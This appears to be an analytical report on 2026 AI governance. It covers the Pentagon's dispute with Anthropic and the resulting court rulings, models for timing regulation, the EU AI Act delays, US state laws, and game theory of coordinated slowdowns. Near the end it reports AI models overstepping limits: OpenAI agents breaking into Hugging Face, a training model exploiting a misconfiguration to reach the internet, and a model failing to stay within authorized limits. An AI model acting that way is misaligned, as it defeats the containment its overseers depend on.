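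President Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. The negotiators kept talking. Shortly before 5:01 p.m., Michael reportedly asked for Amodei, who was in a meeting with his executives and needed more time. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

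At about 10 p.m., Altman was on the phone with Michael, reportedly settling the last details of OpenAI's agreement. Altman announced the agreement that night. It let the military use OpenAI's models on classified systems for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI kept the right to build technical safeguards into the models.

### Did the Pentagon divide and conquer?

A joint refusal was conceivable. According to The Decoder, Altman had said publicly earlier that week that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. But three days was little time to agree on a common position, and the two companies were not on good terms.

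No direct evidence shows that Hegseth chose such a short deadline to keep suppliers from joining forces. His remark about other suppliers shows that he used Anthropic's rivals as leverage. But according to The Decoder, it was Altman who called Michael, so the Pentagon may have taken an opportunity rather than planned the second negotiation. Michael also reportedly preferred Altman to Amodei, so he may not have minded losing Anthropic.

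If Michael did keep the OpenAI framework secret from Anthropic, it could not have pushed Anthropic to sign. But the framework made it easier for the Pentagon to let the deadline pass. On Tuesday, the Pentagon's best-known alternative for classified work was Elon Musk's Grok, which an official said was "on board" but observers considered less advanced than Claude. By Friday, the Pentagon also had a framework with OpenAI.

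The Pentagon also weakened its own threat. Trump reportedly told Hegseth on Friday morning that he had a post ready, and he published it 74 minutes before Anthropic's deadline. By then, signing could have helped Anthropic only if the president was willing to take back a public order. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, which Lin took as a concession that accepting the terms wouldn't have spared the company punishment. But that argument came months later, and on February 24 Hegseth had clearly offered Anthropic a way out.

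In the two-supplier example, a company will refuse alone only if it values its limits at 9 or more. Anthropic's refusal doesn't prove that it cared that much, because it may have expected a smaller loss. If a supplier thinks there is an even chance that a court will cancel its punishment, leaving it with 0 in business instead of −4, it will refuse alone if it values its limits at 7 or more. If refusing also wins it 3 in new business elsewhere, that threshold falls to 4. Anthropic may have considered both possibilities, since it said that Friday that it would sue, and customers later rewarded it.

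The companies may also have wanted different things. OpenAI runs the models for its Pentagon contract only in the cloud, and says this fully rules out autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board. Anthropic had considered and rejected a similar arrangement, reasoning that drones can connect to distant data centers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, adds that a promise not to "direct" autonomous weapons would still allow a model to be part of one, as long as it didn't make the final decision. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". If OpenAI sincerely believed in them, it gave up much less by signing than the example assumes.

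### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it objected to a company having any say over how it used AI. Officials argued that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a company's chief executive. They also argued that legality was the Pentagon's responsibility as the user, and that commanders couldn't stop in an emergency to ask a supplier for permission. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

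Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but claimed the right to refuse to sell Claude for uses it considered unsafe. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't account for how much AI could learn about people from scattered data. It didn't rule out autonomous weapons once the technology was reliable enough. Its limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut down a model once it was in the Pentagon's systems.

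This makes the Pentagon's preference for OpenAI harder to explain as a matter of principle. A technical safeguard can block a request mid-operation, which a contract clause can't do. The Pentagon might reply that it had agreed to OpenAI's safeguards and that OpenAI claimed no right to judge its operations. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not want to "opine on a specific (and legal) military action".

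Both principles can hold if the parties stop doing business, since the Pentagon can refuse to buy a model with limits and Anthropic can refuse to sell one without them. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The courts had to decide the harder question of whether the government could also punish Anthropic in the company's dealings with everyone else.

### How others responded

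Federal agencies responded first. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access to Claude on the same Friday, and by the following Tuesday the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had announced they were doing the same. Some intelligence officials had hoped for a different outcome, and the CIA, which used Claude, reportedly urged both sides to make a deal.

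Private customers responded more slowly and were more divided. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But consumers moved toward Claude in the "QuitGPT" boycott.

Employees of rival companies took a joint stand, though their employers had not. On March 13, two weeks after the deadline, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They filed in their personal capacities, so the brief didn't commit either company to refusing anything. Three days later, four technology trade associations asked to file their own brief. These responses were quick for litigation but came far too late to affect the Friday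 deadline.

Meanwhile, Amodei and Michael kept negotiating. On the morning of March 4, five days after the deadline, Michael thanked Amodei for his latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4.

### Two courts and one set of facts

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Lin suspended the bans on March 26, less than four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace".

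On April 8, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It said that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would mean judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war.

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth used concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she found no sound reason to think Anthropic would do so. She also noted that officials were by then discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

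On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The court applied a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain the military even if the company couldn't touch the model afterwards. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before a designation, but treated this as harmless.

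Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

The different laws explain much of the disagreement between the courts, but the courts also reached opposite conclusions about motive. Lin found that Hegseth acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that he acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The timing supports either view, since Amodei rejected the term and criticized it in the same public statement, the day before the deadline.

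Michael's email of March 4 is just as ambiguous. The government argued that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin replied that a department that feared sabotage wouldn't have been close to a deal, and thought it plausible that officials would have quietly signed a contract after making a public example of the company. The email is also what we would expect if the Pentagon was punishing the company to get better terms and planned to stop once it had them. This explanation would fit the majority's view of the motive but not the Pentagon's claim that it had found a security threat.

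Together, the rulings narrowed the ban on Anthropic. Lin's injunction still blocks the designation under the first law and most related action by other agencies. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own contracts, including work other companies do for it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic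 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive, which is a small number for a prediction. Also that day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

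### What the deadline achieved and what it cost

The Pentagon got OpenAI to accept an "all lawful uses" clause within days, but never got Anthropic to accept it. It could probably have won OpenAI's agreement without threatening anyone, since Hegseth's January memo already required the clause and OpenAI wanted the work. It could then have let Anthropic's contract lapse.

The threat also served as a warning to other suppliers. Adam Connor of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, told Gold before the deadline that it sent them a message not to restrict how the government used their AI. Shoker argues that giving in would have set a precedent for later negotiations. The trade associations' brief suggests that companies took the warning seriously, because it describes their members' fear of similar treatment. But a rule can discourage limits on government use without singling out one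 company. In June, a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that the military depends on.

As a result, the Pentagon lost a model that its staff liked and that it still needed. It reportedly used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In September, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month. So on February 27, its alternative to a deal with Anthropic was an agreement with OpenAI that would take about seven months to replace Claude fully.

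Anthropic could have tried to exploit this weakness by making the switch as difficult as possible. It offered to help instead, which made the deadline much easier for the Pentagon to enforce. The offer may still have been wise, since Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, and Lin later cited the offer as evidence of the company's good faith.

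Anthropic's direct loss was small. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.05% of the company's roughly $380 billion value at the time. The designation was a much bigger threat. The company estimated that the full ban would eliminate between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. However, Lin's injunction blocked much of the ban, and no court has verified these figures. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, a record for a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It might have raised more without the designation, but the designation clearly didn't prevent it from raising large sums.

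OpenAI gained a customer but lost some goodwill. Altman spent the Saturday after the deal answering critics who asked how OpenAI could sign it and still uphold its safety principles. Consumers organized a boycott, and some OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic in court.

The deadline may also have prevented a deal. People on both sides reportedly thought they were only a few words apart on Friday afternoon, and Michael's email suggests they were still close the following Wednesday. The words concerned a serious disagreement about data on Americans, so more time might not have settled it. But Claude was going to stay in the Pentagon's systems for months anyway, so waiting another week would have done the Pentagon very little harm.

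## Choosing when a rule is proposed and when it takes effect

The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to answer. Legislatures usually allow far more time, both to debate a rule and between its adoption and the day it takes effect. They also have to decide how early to propose one. When a technology is new, lawmakers have little evidence of what harm it will do and may write rules against the wrong dangers. If they wait for better evidence, they may face an established industry and millions of people who depend on it.

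This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nuclear power is an example. Military needs shaped the early choice of reactors, and the industry kept to that path even though other designs might have been safer or more efficient (Gans 2024, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*).

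In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the dilemma to explain the company's early positions on regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it couldn't tell what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law could have created pointless paperwork and still missed the main danger. The company therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Lawmakers could then use that evidence to write a stricter law. Amodei thinks the evidence now exists and worries that policy is at least a year behind it.

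The weakness of this plan is that lawmakers have to act twice, and quickly the second time. The EU needed 40 months for its first AI law.

### How regulators learn about harm

Economists have modeled the regulator's problem in several ways, and their advice depends on how society discovers a harm and whether it can then reverse course.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that a new technology may cause a disaster, and that each year without one is a sign that the technology is safe, however few people use it. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to allow the technology first in the industries where it could do the least harm, then in others as confidence in its safety grows.

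Suppose a new technology is 10% more productive than the old one and improves by 4% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. There is a 50% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a rate of 10% a year, and each industry using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. If people discount the future at 10% a year, the paper's formulas imply that an industry should wait about seven years before adopting the technology if the harm would be 1.2 times the industry's output, and about 12 years if it would be twice the output.

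If the technology improved by 9% a year instead of 4%, the second industry should wait about 18 years. A more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and a few years' delay matters less when its benefits are growing that fast. These numbers are only illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt that readers should interpret with caution.

Companies that bear only part of the harm would adopt the technology too quickly. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each industry. If that isn't practical, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

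Gans objects that people often discover a harm only by using the technology. In his model, wider use in the first of two periods makes it more likely that any harm will come to light before the second. Suppose that AI brings benefits of 10 per period, does damage of 30 per period if it is harmful, and the two periods count about equally. Without any chance to learn, using it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three. The best level of use in the first period is then:

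| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |

If people can stop using AI once they discover the harm, full use is best even at a 35% chance of harm. On average, it loses 0.5 in the first period but gains 6.5 in the second. Full use remains worthwhile up to a 50% chance. (A sign error in Gans's January 2024 draft would put this limit at 100%.) If they can't stop, partial use is best, which is more cautious than they would otherwise be at 25% and less cautious at 35%.

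If researchers can find the harm in a laboratory without anyone using the AI, there is no need to speed up adoption to learn about it. When adoption is also irreversible, that is a reason to delay adoption until the results are in.

Schools show why neither assumption about learning is enough. Acemoglu and Lensman give chatbots in secondary schools as an example of a technology that may be impossible to roll back even if it harms learning. Gans uses education as an example of a case where a laboratory might find the immediate effects but miss how students and teachers adapt over several years. Both could be right, in which case a school system has a good reason to try chatbots in some schools before allowing them in all.

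*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) separates permission to test a model from permission to release it. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model to everyone or only to a limited number of test users. After seeing the test results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a limited release, although Anthropic itself decided to limit access.

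Suppose a country has 10 million people, and a model is expected to do an average of $20 more harm than good per user. A test might show that the model is safe, and that possibility is worth an average of $2 to each person in the country, or $20 million in total. Testing on a million users would settle the question, but the expected harm would also be $20 million, which would cancel out the gain. Testing on 250,000 users would reduce the expected harm to $5 million, and if it had a 50% chance of settling the question, the expected gain would be $10 million. If the chance of an answer rises with the square root of the number of users, 250,000 is the best number to test on.

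A developer that counted only half the harm would test on the full million users. A tax of $10 per test user would correct this, but a developer that already counted all the harm would then test on only about 111,000. The regulator can't see what a developer believes, and any developer could claim to be cautious to pay less. A limit of 250,000 users works for both kinds of developer.

The second stage is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the model, so it doesn't help once the weights are published. Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider irreversible releases and say the regulator should allow models it expects to do more good than harm and forbid the rest. But they reach this result by ignoring the second period, which leaves out the value of learning. Gans finds that a small trial can be worthwhile even if its users can never go back.

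### What can happen before a rule takes effect

After a legislature adopts a rule, companies may need time to document how their systems work, hire auditors or redesign products. Regulators need time to hire staff and develop technical standards. But opponents can use that time to lobby for changes, sue, or ask a higher level of government to override the rule. Companies can also leave the market or threaten to. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release in the EU a version of its Llama model that could handle images as well as text, because it found the regulatory environment there too unpredictable.

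Companies may also put off preparing for a rule if they think it could be delayed. Suppose that complying costs a company $10 million if it starts a year ahead and $16 million if it starts in the last few months. If there is a 40% chance that lawmakers will postpone the rule indefinitely, and a company that waited would then pay nothing, waiting costs $9.6 million on average, so the company waits.

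If most companies put off preparing for a rule, few will be ready as its effective date approaches, and lawmakers will have a good reason to postpone it. If companies all expect the date to hold, they will prepare, and lawmakers will have less reason to move it. Which outcome occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other, as in a race driven by fear of missing out.

### The EU's high-risk rules

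The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring began in February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, began in August 2025. Duties for most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

The European Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to amend the Act, on November 19, 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on June 29, 2026. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties were due. These are the main changes:

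| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Each country must have a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised setting for tests | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Generative systems already on sale must mark their output as AI-made | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
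| The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | No change |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the reasons given for the delay in the law itself are late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up their national authorities. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that lawmakers hurried the change through because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready.

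There is no similar evidence that anyone planned to finish in the last week. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, a fifth of the time the original Act took, so the narrow margin probably came from starting late. The approaching date still put pressure on opponents of the delay. If the European Parliament had held out past August 2, companies would have had to meet duties for which the standards weren't ready, and some countries might have had no authority to enforce them. A critic who preferred the original date could therefore reasonably have voted for the delay.

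In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus made only cosmetic changes. If she is right, companies and regulators will have the same argument again in 2027.

Lawmakers set fixed new dates instead of tying them to the publication of the standards, which would have let anyone able to slow down the standards delay the law too. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. But the earlier date, August 2, 2026, was also fixed, and companies that prepared for it paid early for work that others could put off, so some may take the next date less seriously.

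The delay also gave companies 16 more months to launch high-risk systems that are exempt from the duties. A system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the duties, while a rival that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to meet them immediately. The exemption will matter less for systems that companies redesign often, and a stricter rule applies to systems that public authorities use.

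Acemoglu and Lensman recommend nearly the reverse, which is to keep a risky technology out of the most dangerous industries until experience shows that it is safe. The EU already allows AI in hiring and policing, with some exceptions, and will apply its strictest duties later. Guerreiro and colleagues see sandboxes as the EU's version of testing before release, but after a delay, countries don't need to have one until four months before the duties for hiring software begin.

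Frontier developers gained much less from the Omnibus. Since August 2025, they have had to document their general-purpose models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the first year the Commission couldn't fine them for noncompliance, which gave them some time to adjust, but that period ended on schedule. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause.

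The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, just over four months after the Omnibus entered into force. Lawmakers can therefore make a rule apply soon after it becomes law when they think it is urgent and companies need little time to comply.

### State laws and the federal order

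In the United States, the main laws on frontier AI have come from the states, and the federal government has tried to override them. Congress has the clearest power to do so, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, after supporters of a ban also failed to add one to the annual defense bill, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

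An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own. Trump's order used indirect methods instead, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, and told the Commerce Department to review those laws and make some federal broadband funding depend on compliance. It also asked two other agencies to consider national standards that would override state ones. S&P Global noted that the order didn't create a federal framework and that its legality was uncertain.

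The order came just as New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached Governor Kathy Hochul. The Act covered safety plans, outside review and incident reporting for frontier models. The timing might suggest that the White House wanted to discourage her from signing, since she now had to consider the risk of a federal lawsuit and of losing federal money.

However, the New York legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, and it often sends bills to the governor near the end of the year. The order also applied to state laws in general. The failure of the ban in Congress explains the order's date at least as well as the RAISE Act does. The order's purpose is documented, but any plan to issue it while Hochul was deciding is only inferred.

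Hochul signed the Act that month anyway. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers have to register from November 2026, according to Mondaq and WXXI News. Opponents therefore had about a year to respond. A super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on elections, had already said it would target the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors. Defeating him could keep a supporter of state regulation out of Congress and serve as a warning to other state legislators, though it wouldn't repeal the Act.

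The order didn't stop other states from passing laws either. Illinois passed SB 315, a transparency law, in early 2026, according to Amodei, and California enacted more AI laws that September. As of October, New York's start date hadn't changed. If the aim was to stop states from regulating frontier AI, the order had achieved little in its first ten months.

It may also have had effects that are harder to see, since a state that fears losing money can drop a bill or write a milder one. New York did amend the RAISE Act in 2026, lowering the fines and bringing it closer to SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law. But when Hochul signed the Act, she presented the two laws as a common standard for the leading technology states, so she may have wanted them to be similar regardless of what the White House did.

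The state's normal calendar explains the dates of the California laws, so they need no strategic explanation. In even-numbered years, the legislature finishes at the end of August and the governor has until September 30 to sign or veto its bills. Most new laws take effect on January 1. SB 53 became law in late September 2025 and took effect three months later, a normal gap for California, though it left opponents much less time than the year New York allowed.

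### Why a developer might support regulation

Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and campaigned for a federal transparency standard. Amodei says the aim was to help the public and scientists see risks as they emerged. The laws he describes fit that explanation, because they require companies to publish information that outsiders would otherwise struggle to get.

A company that operates nationwide also benefits from uniform rules. If three states ask for similar safety reports, it can reuse most of the work from the first report for the others. Laws in several large states give Congress a model to copy and give companies a reason to ask for a single national rule. These effects could help Anthropic even if the laws did nothing for safety.

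A less flattering explanation is that regulation hurts smaller competitors more. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 5% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, but 0.05% for one that takes in $10 billion. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favor. Economists call this *regulatory capture*, and Guerreiro and colleagues consider it a significant risk in AI.

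This explanation is weaker for laws that apply only to frontier models. Very few small companies build these models, so most startups would pay nothing. Well-funded challengers about to reach the frontier would have the most to lose.

Anthropic's newer proposal is stricter. Amodei wants independent testers to examine models above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. That power could badly hurt Anthropic, as the emergency order against Fable 5 showed. The proposal is therefore better evidence of concern about safety than Anthropic's support for disclosure laws.

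It is still not conclusive, because a company that already pays for extensive testing would have to change less than a rival that doesn't. After its disputes with the administration, Anthropic also has its own reasons to want the proposal's protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. It would be more revealing if Anthropic supported a rule that was harder on itself than on its competitors.

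## Slowing down first and asking others to follow

A company can also adopt a rule that slows it down before any law requires it, and ask its competitors to do the same. If they follow, everyone gets more time to make powerful AI safe. If they don't, the company loses part of its lead, and powerful AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

### When a first step works

The result depends largely on what the competitors want. Suppose two developers each choose whether to continue at full speed or slow down, and each gets these payoffs:

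| | The other continues | The other slows |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4 | 10 |
| Slow | 1 | 7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the Pentagon's two suppliers. Both developers would rather slow down together, which is worth 7 to each, than race, which is worth 4 to each. But whatever the other does, each gets 3 more by continuing than by slowing down.

Now suppose that a developer racing on alone gets 6 instead of 10, perhaps because it worries more about causing an accident:

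| | The other continues | The other slows |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4 | 6 |
| Slow | 1 | 7 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer wants to do what the other does, whether that is slowing down or continuing. With these payoffs, each will slow down only if it sees at least a 75% chance that the other will too.

In the assurance game, one developer can remove the doubt by visibly slowing down first. Its rival then gets 7 by following and 6 by racing on, so it follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 10 by racing on, and the developer that slowed down first gets 1.

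A developer usually doesn't know which of these games describes its rival. Its payoff from going first is 7 if the rival follows and 1 if not, compared with 4 if nobody slows down, so a full slowdown is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 50% likely to follow. A small trial step requires less confidence. A step that lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, but leads to a joint slowdown whenever the rival responds, is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above one in six.

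But a small step is also less convincing, and giving up more doesn't necessarily help. A developer that secretly plans to keep racing gains 6 if it tricks its rival into slowing down, while a sincere one gains only 3 from a joint slowdown, so the cheat would be willing to give up more to look sincere. A better signal is one that hurts cheats most, such as letting in outsiders who would notice if the developer kept racing.

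Outside checks can help even in the prisoner's dilemma if the developers face the same choice repeatedly and each permanently returns to racing once it catches the other cheating. Slowing down is then worthwhile if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the required chance rises to about 71%.

### Promises that depend on rivals

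AI companies have usually made their safety promises depend on what their own models can do. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these if-then commitments. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must have safeguards that stop consumers from using it that way, delaying the model if necessary.

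A *conditional commitment* binds a company only while its rivals meet some condition. In theory, this can solve the prisoner's dilemma. If two developers each promise to slow down as long as the other does, and each can check whether the other has, neither risks slowing down alone. They get 7 each if both make the promise and 4 each otherwise, so neither loses anything by making it.

A condition can also give everyone an excuse not to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recalls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. Its author had dismissed the pledge in June as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

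Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards against catastrophic risks, now contains a condition of this kind. The original policy required the company to pause training if its safety procedures couldn't keep up with its models. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that requirement. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic will no longer pause if it believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* instead reports that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as good.

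Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Binding only the leader makes some sense, since a leader that pauses delays the most advanced models, while a follower that pauses just falls further behind. But when two companies are level, neither has to stop. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it leads.

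OpenAI's exception depends instead on its rivals' safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. A rival that released an equally powerful model with excellent safeguards could therefore free Anthropic from pausing without triggering OpenAI's exception. This provision may change, because Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

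Exceptions like these give the least careful developer a lot of influence. If a company has four rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards, the chance that all four keep them is only 66%.

Changing a promise also makes the next one less believable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke commitments people had relied on, which made later coordination with rivals and governments harder. He gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance. He reports that Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, supported the change and had come to see specific commitments as a mistake. In the assurance game, where each developer needs to be 75% sure that the other will slow down, a history of withdrawn promises could be enough to prevent a joint slowdown.

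### From the employees' letter to OpenAI's pauses

Employees called for a slower pace before their chief executives did. By July 28, 1,134 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these, 267 signed anonymously. Anonymity made it easier for people to join without being the first on their team to speak up, but harder for outsiders to tell who was behind the statement.

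OpenAI slowed down in August because of its own security problems. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company thought Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. For two weeks, it paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, then restarted it on August 28.

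On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that if a slowdown bought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities, and developers used the time to improve *alignment* (making AI systems act as people intend), it could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarizes his plan:

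- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to let in evaluators too. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it.

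Altman's pledge is the clearest example from 2026 of one company matching another's first step. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and the evaluators don't see everything. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has had six researchers working with Anthropic under this arrangement since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In an earlier review, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

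OpenAI's next pause also followed a security failure. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly hadn't stayed reliably within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

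OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but these pauses are weak evidence that companies slow down when their rivals do. The August pause came before Amodei's essay, and a company whose model has just escaped its controls has good reason to stop even if it has no competitors.

### Pachocki's common limit

A pause that lasts until one company is satisfied is hard for others to match, since they don't know what would satisfy it. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit based on a number that every developer can calculate.

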